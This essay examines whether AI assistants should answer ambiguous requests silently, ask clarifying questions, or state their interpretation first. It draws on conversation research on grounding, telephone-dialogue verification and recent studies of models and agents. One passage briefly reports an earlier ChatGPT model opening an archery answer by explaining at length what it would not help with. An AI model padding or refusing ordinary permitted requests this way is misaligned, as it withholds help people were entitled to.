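# Should AI assistants say how they read a request before answering it?

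## How people settle what was meant, and what an assistant can do with an unclear request

People leave things out when they write requests to AI assistants, and many words and names have more than one meaning, so a request often fits several readings. A request is underspecified when it leaves out or blurs something that the right answer depends on. The assistant can then answer based on one reading without mentioning it, ask the user what they meant, or state its reading and answer on that basis.

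Take the request "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?", an example from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how it wants its models to behave. There is a Rochester in New York and another in Minnesota. An assistant could send back any of four replies:

- A silent answer: "Popular colleges include the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology." Both are in New York, which the reply leaves unsaid.
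- A clarifying question, which the assistant asks before answering, to find out which reading the user meant: "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?"
- An answer with a stated interpretation, a sentence in which the assistant says which reading its answer follows: "Here are some popular colleges in Rochester, New York. Tell me if you meant a different Rochester." The list comes next.
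- An answer covering both readings, with one list for New York and another for Minnesota.

The best reply depends on who is asking. The silent answer gives a student in upstate New York everything she needs, and the other three replies only make her read or type more. For a student in Minnesota, the same answer is a silent misreading, which means the assistant has acted on the wrong reading without saying so. He may not find out until he looks up a campus address. The clarifying question gets him the right list after an extra turn. The stated interpretation also gets him the right list, provided he reads the words "New York" and writes back. The reply with both lists includes the one he needs but is twice as long as necessary.

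Researchers have built systems for most of these. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three families. In query rewriting, the system uses the earlier conversation to make a vague question precise before answering it (in their example, "How many do I have?" becomes a question about segments). The user does not see the rewrite, and the survey rates the risk as high if it is wrong. A long answer that covers every valid reading gives the user some awareness at low risk. A clarifying question gives full awareness and is rated as having no risk, which is too favorable because the reply contains no answer. None of the three families includes stating the interpretation, but a query-rewriting system could easily do this by showing the user the precise question it already has.

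### Grounding

People have the same trouble with each other and mostly resolve it as they talk. Psychologists use the term grounding for how partners in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the Stanford psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) based their account on a large collection of everyday British conversations, taped in and around universities without the speakers' knowledge. They start from the premise that saying a question aloud is not enough to ask it. In one recording, a man wants to know "how much does Norman get off". His partner says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh", and answers "only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer remark that if the partner had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have shown that he had misunderstood, and they would have needed several more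 turns to sort it out.

On this account, every contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person presents an utterance to the other, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People don't aim for perfect understanding, and how much is enough depends on what they are doing. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes a man arranging to meet someone. If he really hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that his message got through. Skantze's thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* gives the example of a travel agent who repeats "to Paris" back to a customer because a ticket to the wrong city would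 be a serious mistake, while the customer has no need to repeat the agent's name. Skantze says that how much evidence people should give depends on how uncertain they are, how serious a misunderstanding would be, and how much effort it takes to provide the evidence. Most arguments about what an assistant should do with "Rochester" will depend on the same three factors.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest. The listener can keep paying attention, start on the relevant next contribution (such as an answer), acknowledge with a nod or an "uh huh", demonstrate understanding, for example by paraphrasing, or repeat the speaker's own words. An answer therefore gives information and also shows how the person answering understood the question. In one of their recordings, a speaker asks who evaluates the property and is told it is the surveyor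 for the building society. The asker rejects the answer and explains that he meant who decides the asking price. Conversation analysts call this a third-turn repair, because the correction comes in the third turn, counting the misunderstood question as the first.

An assistant that answers without saying how it read the request relies on this mechanism alone, but the user can learn little about that reading from the answer unless they could recognise an answer to a different question. The word "surveyor" revealed the misreading because the asker knew that surveyors do not set asking prices. A list headed by the Rochester Institute of Technology reveals the misreading only to someone who knows where that institute is, and people who ask about colleges in a town often don't know much about them yet.

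The top of the list also needs adjusting for this problem. Repeating someone's words verbatim protects well against mishearing, which is why people do it with telephone numbers, but it doesn't clarify an ambiguous name. An assistant that opens with "Sure, here are some popular colleges in Rochester" has displayed the user's words without showing which Rochester it means. The useful evidence is a paraphrase that adds something the user did not say, here "New York". Skantze reports a similar argument by the dialogue researcher David Traum, that a demonstration may be stronger than a display because the listener has to process the content to produce it.

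A clarifying question also has a counterpart in ordinary talk, called a side sequence. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, one speaker says, "What shall we do about this boy then". The other asks, "Duveen?", and answers only after the first murmurs assent. The question delays the answer by two very short turns and addresses exactly the part that was unclear.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that conversation partners try to minimise their joint effort in settling what was meant. This became the principle of least collaborative effort, and it replaced an older idea that a speaker should produce a brief and fully adequate sentence the first time. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give three reasons why real speakers don't: they are short of time, they make mistakes, and they often don't know enough about the listener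 to design the perfect sentence. It can take less work overall to say something rough and let the partner help. Someone who types "Rochester" without a state is doing what people normally do, and may well assume that the assistant knows where she is.

Theorists disagree over whether people need positive evidence that they were understood or only the absence of complaint. Clark and Brennan hold that people who looked only for signs of trouble would often accept things with little justification. Skantze, following Traum, answers that people do settle for silence in many situations. A lecturer does not wait for each listener to nod, and the sender of an email does not always require a receipt. Skantze proposes that the evidence partners need depends on how sure of understanding they must be for their current purpose. This seems right for assistants too. An assistant may be able to answer a question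 about colleges without saying how it read the question, but it should say which Rochester it means before booking a flight there.

### What typing and long answers change

Clark and Brennan also described how the medium changes the effort each move takes. They compared face-to-face talk, the telephone, letters, email and what they called keyboard teleconferencing, in which two people type to each other on screens. The last is the closest to a chat with an assistant. Typing takes more effort than speaking, so people use fewer words, and typed requests will tend to leave more out. Changing speakers also takes more effort. In speech a partner can ask "Duveen?" and have the answer within a second, but in a chat the user must read the question, type a reply, send it and wait. Clark and Brennan observe that when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, people try to do more within a turn. An assistant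 does this when it states its reading and answers in the same message.

Speakers who have a lot to convey usually say it in parts and wait after each for a sign that the listener has understood. An expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump, for example, says which spout to take, waits for "okay", and then says where to put it. An assistant's answer of several hundred words has no such pauses. If the first line assumes the wrong Rochester, the rest does too, and the user may have no chance to object until the whole answer is on the screen. More work is wasted when the assistant has spent an hour on a task before replying.

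Typing has an advantage over speech because users can reread text. If an assistant states its interpretation at the top of an answer, the user can go back to it when something further down looks odd.

The theory fits assistants less well when it comes to whose effort counts. When two people talk, long explanations tire the speaker, which keeps them short. An assistant can produce another three hundred words with very little effort, but the user has to read them. So the joint effort that Clark and his colleagues describe becomes, in practice, the user's alone: writing the request, reading the reply, and noticing and correcting mistakes.

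### Explicit and implicit verification

Engineers faced these trade-offs well before chatbots, in telephone systems with poor speech recognition. They settled on two standard techniques. In explicit verification, the system asks the user to confirm its reading before it continues. If a caller says she would like to travel to Amsterdam, it asks "Do you want to go to Amsterdam?" and waits for a yes. In implicit verification, the system states its reading as it continues, so the user has to interrupt to correct it. It says "To Amsterdam. From where do you want to leave?" and takes Amsterdam as settled unless she objects.

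Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls to two Dutch train-timetable systems and printed one that went badly. The caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?", an implicit verification of a town he had never mentioned. He repeated Reuver, but in its next question the system gave his destination as Utrecht. Some turns later it asked for explicit verification, "So you want to travel from Eindhoven to Zutphen today at 20.00?", and he could simply say no and give the right town again.

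Implicit verification is quick when the system is right. When the system is wrong, the caller has to both answer the new question and reject an assumption built into it, which people find awkward. Callers' replies averaged about three words after a correct implicit verification and about seven after a wrong one. After explicit verifications, they averaged under two words when the system was right and about three and a half when it was wrong. Only 29 of the implicit verifications in this comparison contained an error, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference is large.

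A stated interpretation resembles implicit verification in that the assistant shows its reading, carries on, and treats silence as consent. But the timetable system followed its implicit verification with a question, so the caller had to reply anyway and could correct the town in the same reply. An assistant follows its stated interpretation with the answer, so the user may leave without replying. However, the assistant can state its reading in a separate sentence and invite correction, so the user doesn't have to pick out a hidden assumption.

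The timetable systems also set every caller's travel date to today by default, without telling the caller. A wrong default is more like an assistant's mistakes than mishearing is, because an assistant that receives typed text has the exact words and goes wrong by filling in what they leave open. Krahmer and colleagues found no significant difference between callers' reactions to wrong defaults and to recognition errors, which is some reason to think that the experience with telephone systems carries over to assistants.

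Designers commonly chose between the techniques based on the system's confidence in what it had heard. In the usual scheme, as Skantze describes it, the system rejected the least certain guesses, asked about somewhat more certain ones, displayed its understanding of those that were more certain still, and accepted the most certain without comment. Designers mostly fixed the thresholds in advance, whatever the context. This was a weakness because a guess that is 80 per cent likely to be right may be good enough for listing colleges but far too uncertain for booking a plane ticket.

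### The ways a request can be unclear

Linguists have classified ambiguity in many ways without agreeing on one scheme. Tanjim and colleagues compare four earlier schemes and propose three broad classes. Syntactic ambiguity arises when a sentence has more than one structure ("I saw the man with a telescope"), semantic ambiguity when a word or a whole sentence has more than one meaning, and contextual ambiguity when the context needed to determine the answer is missing. The boundaries between classes are not sharp. A question about the "real name" of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film counts in one scheme as a question with a missing element and in another as a clash between what the user literally wrote and what they probably meant.

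For choosing a reply it is more useful to sort requests by what the assistant would need to know.

An ambiguous word or name, such as Rochester, has a few meanings. An assistant needs only two or three words to say which one its answer assumes.

A question is missing scope when it doesn't specify the period, place or group it covers. "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" has this problem, since the men's team won it in 1954, 1974 and 1990. The obvious choice is to cover every reading by giving all three dates, which take no longer to read than a question about which one the user wants. Similarly, an assistant can answer "Who has scored the most goals in world football?" with one name for the men's game and one for the women's.

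Missing preferences are harder to handle. A user who asks for a good laptop without mentioning price, weight, battery life or intended use leaves too many possible readings to list. The assistant can state only the one or two assumptions that most shaped its recommendation, such as "assuming you want to spend under $1,000".

An unclear purpose is the easiest kind of ambiguity to miss, because every word of the request may be plain. Someone who asks whether a clause in a lease is normal may want reassurance before signing or grounds to negotiate, and the best answer depends on which.

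One request can be unclear in several of these ways. "Popular" in the Rochester question could mean large, hard to get into or well liked by students, and "colleges" may or may not include two-year community colleges. An assistant that asks which state the user means still has to interpret both words silently or ask again. No reply can state every choice behind it, so an assistant that states its interpretation must also choose which part is worth stating.

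### Hedges, plans and written reasoning

Some other things that assistants write resemble stated interpretations but serve a different purpose. An assistant hedges about facts to warn that its answer may be false, as in "I think the Rochester Institute of Technology has about 17,000 students," whereas it states an interpretation to show which question it is answering. It can be certain of every college on both lists without knowing which list the user wants. With the stock phrase "if I understand you correctly," an assistant admits doubt about its reading but doesn't say what that reading is, so the user has nothing to correct.

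In a plan, the assistant states what it is going to do. From "I'll look up the colleges and sort them by enrolment", the user can tell that the assistant took "popular" to mean having the most students, but not which state it will search. Plans matter most when the assistant acts on files or accounts, but a plan can be as ambiguous as the request. If the assistant writes "I'll delete the old drafts", the user still doesn't know which drafts it counts as old.

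Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply, and may consider at length there whether the user meant New York or Minnesota. Users often don't see this reasoning. OpenAI, for example, classes its models' hidden reasoning as privileged information that the assistant should not reveal without permission. Even when a product does show the reasoning, it can run to pages and include readings the model rejected along with the one it kept. A stated interpretation, by contrast, is part of the reply to the user and names one reading. It is faithful only if that reading actually shaped the answer.

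## The case for answering on the most likely reading without comment

People who leave things out of a request to save effort trust the listener to fill them in, which *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) calls a division of labour. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. An assistant that opens with "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York" tells a student who lives there something she thought too obvious to type.

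On this view, an assistant should, like a good listener, answer without first saying how it read the request. It will usually guess what the user meant, and when it doesn't, the user can say so in the next message.

### Ambiguous references in a building task

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied how people handle ambiguous phrases when working together. They used 100 dialogues between pairs of people building structures out of coloured blocks in a Minecraft-like virtual world. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but could not place blocks. The other, the builder, placed them on the architect's instructions. Earlier researchers had marked the phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end", and others had marked the players' clarifying questions. Madge and colleagues merged the two sets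 of annotations to see whether the ambiguous phrases led to the questions.

The builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous references. The dialogues contain 16 ambiguous references to things in the virtual world, and the builders asked about none of them. Of another 24 ambiguous references to something in the conversation itself, only one was even loosely related to a later question. The dialogues do contain 182 clarification questions, but these were mostly about details the architect had left out ("what color blocks?"). Builders also tended to place the blocks first and then check with "like that?".

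Many of the ambiguous phrases didn't need clarifying. When an architect says "that's perfect", it makes no difference whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. But guessing sometimes wasted work. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder acted on a wrong guess and had to make extensive changes.

The researchers then gave language models the same dialogues up to the same points and let them reply. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, asked about none of the 16 references to things in the world. It asked about one of them when the prompt told it to think step by step, and three when the prompt also included a worked example. The newer Llama 3.3 asked about five, the most of any model. So the models asked about ambiguous references somewhat more than people did, but the researchers found that the models asked less than people about missing details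 of the task.

These counts probably overstate how often the models would ask on their own, because the builder's prompt required them to include a question if an instruction might be unclear. The models were also small or old by the standards of 2026, a single person judged which questions were relevant, and nobody measured whether the questions would have saved any work. The human half of the comparison is more useful here because it shows that people who are free to ask often act on an ambiguous phrase and wait to see whether their partner objects.

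### What context and memory can fill in

A request that looks vague by itself may be clear in context. OpenAI gives an example in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its announcement of the model that became ChatGPT's default in May. A user sends a picture of some algebra with the words "look okay?". Both the old and the new model treated this as a request to check the working, and it would be silly for either to state that interpretation before answering.

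Ellinger and Groh tested how five models from 2024 and 2025 interpreted pronouns. In one example, they gave a model a sentence about a helicopter and one about a drum, then asked "Why can it fly?". Only the helicopter can, and on questions like this every model was right at least 90 per cent of the time in each of five languages. They then added an owl, so that "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. A reply now counted as correct if the model asked which one the user meant, hedged, or covered both. GPT-4o did this 81 per cent of the time in English, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did it less than 13 per cent of the time in every language. The models were good at using context that settled the meaning, but some often answered as though the meaning were settled when it wasn't.

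Memory gives an assistant more evidence about what a user means. If a user asked last week about bus routes in Minnesota, the assistant can probably tell which Rochester he means today. *IntPro* (2026) describes a system that records the situations a user has been in and what the user wanted in each. When the current conversation is not enough to work out what the user wants, the system searches these records and passes its conclusion to the model that writes the answer.

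OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant promotes memory with an example in which a user asks "What new tea place should I try?" without giving a city or any preferences. The older model recommends places in San Francisco, where the user lives. The newer one uses past chats to choose places that suit the user's taste. However, its reply begins "Since you already hit Asha Tea House pretty often" and goes on to name the kind of tea the user seems to prefer, so the assistant states its interpretation, quite naturally, in the first sentence. ChatGPT also lets users see which saved memories and past chats it used for an answer, though OpenAI warns that this view may be incomplete. This suggests a compromise in which the assistant answers without comment and the user can look up what it relied on.

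More context does not make a model better at detecting when its guess may be wrong. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that giving models retrieved documents made their answers more accurate, but also made the models less likely to ask a question or say they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A model may also have the right fact and not use it, as *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) reports for finance questions.

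Guessing is also harder when a request leaves many things open. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for three tasks, such as giving travel advice. They left some out of the prompt and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41 per cent of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time, a demanding standard. The figure was 71 per cent for requirements about format but only 23 per cent for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The guesses also changed when models were updated. After one update, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

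Yang and colleagues think all this matters less to ordinary users than to developers, because a user needs only one satisfactory answer and can keep trying until they get one.

### What a wrong guess costs

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that wrong guesses are easy to correct. They gave ambiguous requests to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and had a second model play the user. In one condition, GPT-5.4 had no instructions about ambiguity and mostly answered straight away. In another, they instructed it to ask when it detected an ambiguity. If an answer followed the wrong reading, the simulated user said what was wrong and GPT-5.4 tried again.

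| Task | Answering directly: final accuracy | Average turns | Told to ask: final accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 63.5% | 1.9 | 59.8% | 4.2 |
| Database queries | 66.2% | 1.8 | 61.7% | 3.3 |
| Charts from tables of data | 69.5% | 1.8 | 70.1% | 2.3 |

Answering directly was about as accurate in the end, or slightly better, and it always took fewer turns.

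The first guess was often wrong, though. When GPT-5.4 answered general-knowledge questions directly, only 32 per cent of the conversations were free of wrong assumptions and needless questions. That figure mostly reflects how the researchers built the test, so it doesn't refute the idea that assistants usually guess right. They ran each question once for every reading it allowed, and the general-knowledge questions had 3.2 readings on average. A model that always chose the most popular reading would be right at the first attempt only about a third of the time. The test gave each reading equal weight, but real users presumably mean the most popular one more often than that.

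Correcting a misreading may be getting easier, too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026 to better understand the goal behind a question, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*. The company also said the model should adapt when users push back "instead of repeating its original approach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want*.

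A preamble, by contrast, adds reading to every answer. If an assistant misreads one request in twenty and always states its interpretation, nineteen people read a sentence they didn't need so that one can catch the mistake.

Stating the assumed reading can cause errors when a program processes the reply. Suppose a developer's software asks a model for a database query and runs whatever comes back. If the reply begins "I'm assuming you mean calendar years", the database will probably return an error. This is a good reason to keep commentary out of the query, but the developer can have the model put it elsewhere in the reply. Madge and colleagues required their builder models to reply only in JSON, a format that programs can read, with separate fields for the blocks to add, the model's confidence and a question. A developer could add a field for the assumed reading, which would be useful as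 long as somebody reads it.

### What OpenAI has cut from ChatGPT's replies

Throughout 2026, OpenAI has been making its everyday chat models' replies shorter and more direct. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it changed the models in February to put the most important information first more reliably, in March to cut teaser phrases such as "If you want…", and in late May to produce fewer overly long replies. When it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, the company said the model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. In August, it promised more focused answers in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI as saying that the updated model will "avoid extra detail when it does not help".

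OpenAI came closest to addressing this question in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a model released in March. It said that it had reduced unnecessary caveats and preambles, and that the update directly reflected user feedback. A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to find out what annoys them, so this is decent evidence that many people dislike reading through other material before the answer.

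The evidence that users dislike stated interpretations is weaker. In the examples OpenAI published, the previous model begins an answer about archery by explaining at length what it will not help with, and tells someone who can't find love in San Francisco "you're not broken". The model doesn't say how it read the request in either opening. In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that the model could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", so users had noticed bad guesses as well.

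OpenAI has taken the opposite approach for longer work. Two days after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it is still working. The company seems to think people will put up with more explanation when a mistake would waste more of their time.

### Two conditions

The case for answering without comment depends on the assistant usually guessing right and the user noticing when it guesses wrong. Suppose an assistant misreads ten requests in a hundred. If users notice and correct nine of those misreadings, one request in the hundred ends with an answer to the wrong question. If they catch only three, seven do. Both rates have to be measured, but most of the evidence for answering without comment comes from settings where users were certain, or very likely, to notice a misreading.

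In the building task, the architect knew what the finished structure should look like and could object as soon as a block went in the wrong place. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user was even more reliable, because the software checked every answer against the intended reading and identified any wrong assumption for the model. A student from Minnesota looking at a list of colleges in New York has no such help in spotting a misreading.

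Both conditions are harder to meet for research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three of these agents complete questions and versions with something missing. The reports generally met the original need less well when the researchers removed a question's scope or replaced its technical terms with vague ones. Removing preferences usually did less harm. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the reports' claims about as well as they did with the complete questions. A user can therefore receive a well-sourced report on a slightly different question and be unable to tell from the footnotes.

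Another of their results gives some support to answering without comment. In three of four comparisons, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption and carried on than when it showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the questions where agents stated an assumption may simply have been harder. Stating an assumption also helps mainly by letting the user correct it, and there was no user to do so in these tests.

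To find out what people leave out of their requests, the same team had collected three junior researchers' conversations with one of the agents and picked those in which the person rewrote the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first, so people do repair their requests. But this selection excludes conversations in which someone got an answer to the wrong question and was content with it.

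Whether users notice a misreading probably depends on why they left something out. The student in upstate New York didn't type the state because it was obvious to her, and she would notice at once if the assistant listed colleges in Minnesota. Someone who asks when West Germany won the World Cup may not know that it won more than once. His question gives the assistant little sign of which win he means, and if it replies "1974", he has no reason to object.

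## The case for asking before answering

If a man asks when West Germany won the World Cup and the assistant replies "Which time?", he learns, before settling on a date, that there was more than one win.

People who favour asking point out that only the user knows what he meant. If a student has never said which Rochester he means, an assistant can't find out by reasoning for longer or searching the web. It can state its guess, but the student has to notice a wrong guess to correct it. Asking avoids this problem because the assistant waits for his reply before answering.

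The argument is stronger when the work is long or hard to undo. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete some old drafts, and the assistant reports afterwards that it took "old" to mean anything from before this year. It has been open about its reading, but that does not restore the drafts.

### What a late correction costs

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they removed a piece of information from each task in a set and supplied it partway through, in a message that began something like "By the way, I should have mentioned". For tasks where the missing piece was the goal, the results table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

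| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks using software tools | Code repairs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

On the tool tasks, a correction had to come almost at once to be useful, and by 70 per cent of the way through it was worthless. On code repairs, even a very late correction helped. Each column covers only about 20 combinations of model and task, so the variation within a column means little. Timing made no clear difference on a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, but those were so hard that agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

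The researchers also let three models from 2025 decide when to ask questions during the simulated company's tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came nearly halfway through on average. Models often recognise an ambiguity but don't ask about it.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking first helps on larger jobs. Its 100 programming tasks were based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could ask any number of questions of a client played by another model. It then had to write the software without further help, and it passed only if the software met every test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 per cent of the tasks without asking questions, 49 per cent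 when it could ask them, and 75 per cent when given the complete requirements. The figures for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash were 5, 39 and 71 per cent.

These gains are very large, but they probably overstate how much a real client would benefit from the questions. The tests used fixed commands and file formats, some of which the agent could get only by asking, so a sensible program could fail because it took input in a different form. The simulated client also had access to every requirement and always replied, and a supervisor model checked its replies.

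Research agents seem to have the same problem. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that agents left to work alone on ambiguous requests often run for a long time and return unsatisfactory results. The researchers train agents to ask before starting.

### How a system can decide when to ask

An assistant that asked about everything unclear would be exhausting, so it needs a way to choose when to ask. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, divide the problem into three steps: deciding whether to ask, asking the question, and using the user's reply to answer the original request. In their example, a user asks "Who won the US Open?" A system that answers directly names Novak Djokovic. One that first asks "Which event?" and learns that the user means the women's singles can name Coco Gauff.

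In the first step, a question is worth asking when the meaning of the request is in doubt and the model would know the answer once the user clarified it. Spotting an ambiguity isn't enough. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it hardly ever does, so asking would usually be unnecessary. Low confidence in the answer isn't a good guide either, because the model may be unsure only because it doesn't know the facts, and then clarifying the request won't help.

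Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, estimates doubt about the meaning by simulating the user:

1. The model writes the clarifying question it would ask.
2. It writes ten replies that a user might give, with some randomness so that they can differ.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The system treats each group's share of the replies as the probability of that reading, and calculates the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

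Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of reading i. It is zero if all the replies mean the same thing, and for two readings it reaches its maximum of 1 when they are equally likely. One example is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", which could refer to awards won or to nominations. The simulated users meant awards won 80 per cent of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.72. In another example, the model had to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. The replies split 60 to 40 between part of a car and a storage box, which gives an entropy of 0.97, so the system would ask about the trunk first.

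Entropy ranks the requests, but the developer has to decide what share of them should prompt a question, such as 10 per cent. The system then asks about those with the highest entropy. Zhang and Choi suggest asking often when the stakes are high and seldom when the user is in a hurry.

They tested the method with GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2 on general-knowledge questions, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Clarifying every request usually helped. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 52 to 62 per cent when the intended reading was the one people had originally answered. It rose from 23 to 41 per cent when every reading counted equally, so clarifying questions helped more when users meant something less common. In translation, GPT-3 went from 50 to 86 per cent, while the Llama models, whose French was poor, got slightly worse.

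Choosing which requests to ask about worked much less well. The best result came from GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions, where asking about 30 per cent of them brought 49 per cent of the improvement from asking about all of them. Picking the same number at random would bring about 30 per cent. Averaged over all six combinations of model and task tested, INTENT-SIM brought 14 per cent of the improvement when 10 per cent of requests were asked about, and just over 30 per cent when 30 per cent were, which is no better than picking at random.

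Zhang and Choi first circulated the method in 2023, and newer models may be much better at predicting users' replies. The tests also assumed good questions, because the researchers used ones written by GPT-3.5, which had seen all the possible readings, instead of having the system write its own. Entropy doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so a 60 to 40 split gets the same score whether the assistant is about to translate a sentence or delete a folder.

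### Good and poor questions

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a search engine asks clarifying questions of varying quality. They gave 89 people search tasks, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and showed some of them questions above the search results. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A middling one asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue hospital in New York.

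People clicked on a reply to 63 per cent of the good questions and 26 per cent of the poor ones. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.33 without questions, 3.00 with only poor ones and 3.65 with only good ones. With good questions, people also found about three relevant pages per task instead of two, but they spent 90 seconds searching instead of 67. The researchers did not report any of the differences between searching with and without questions as statistically significant, so these differences are only suggestive.

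Middling questions scored 3.63 in those ratings, about the same as good ones. But in another experiment, reported in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that middling questions, like poor ones, did harm, and that people might be better off without them.

The number of suggested answers offered with a clarifying question seems to matter too. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings of clarifying questions from Microsoft's search engine Bing. In the larger of its two sets of ratings, people rated 65 per cent of questions with two suggested answers as good, compared with 85 per cent of those with five. Questions about a specific aspect of the topic generally did better than vague ones such as "What are you trying to do?". Short, ambiguous searches benefited most from a question.

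All this evidence comes from search pages, where the results usually appear alongside the clarifying question. Someone who sees a silly question about a hospital can ignore it and click on a result. In a chat, the question usually replaces the answer, so a poor question wastes a whole turn.

### How research and coding agents ask

Companies have built questions into the products where a wrong start would waste the most work. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for its research agent, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions to confirm the user's goals before the research begins. It also proposes a research plan that the user can edit first, which works much like explicit verification. The user can still interrupt the research to change its focus.

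Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four suggested answers, and work pauses until the user replies. Developers can add a box for typing a different answer. The questions are especially common in plan mode, in which Claude explores the existing code and proposes a plan before changing anything.

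Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the company arrived at this design. Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but answering them took users longer than it should have. The team first had Claude send its questions with a finished plan. This confused the model, and it was unclear what should happen if the user's answers contradicted the plan. A coding agent that states how it reads a request and asks about that reading in the same message can have the same problem.

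### Objections to asking

Each question adds a turn for the user, and in Dutta and colleagues' tests the extra turns brought little or no gain in accuracy. Supporters of asking can concede the point for quick questions, where a new answer takes seconds, but one more turn is little to add to an hour of research. *IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, measures how many turns and how much text the questions take and how closely the report matches what the user wanted, so developers can compare the two.

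If the agent asks after the user has gone to lunch, a question that takes ten seconds to answer can delay the work by an hour. This is another reason to ask at the start, while the user is still at the keyboard.

Users may also reply carelessly or not know the answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people read a product description and then answer yes-or-no questions so that a system could find the product. Participants answered 17 per cent of the questions wrongly and were unsure about another 10 per cent. The system quietly corrected mistakes in the first group but acted on them in the second. The second group answered an average of 21 questions per product, compared with 11 in the first, and 34 per cent said they had stopped because they were tired, compared with 14 per cent in the first.

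Better questions would remove some of these errors. The system used a template to ask whether some word was "relevant" to the product, and people almost always answered a few of these questions wrongly. A question like "New York or Minnesota?" is much easier to answer. But some people don't know what they want until they see it. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients left some requirements out of their first message. On average, they revealed 69 per cent of these in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest later. A client who hasn't yet thought about refunds can't give a useful answer about them on the first day.

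An agent may misunderstand a user's reply to its question even when the reply is correct. Li and colleagues found that models still got about 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements wrong after the client had fully explained them. Users may not catch such mistakes, because clarifying questions can make people check the answer less carefully, as *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found with 180 participants.

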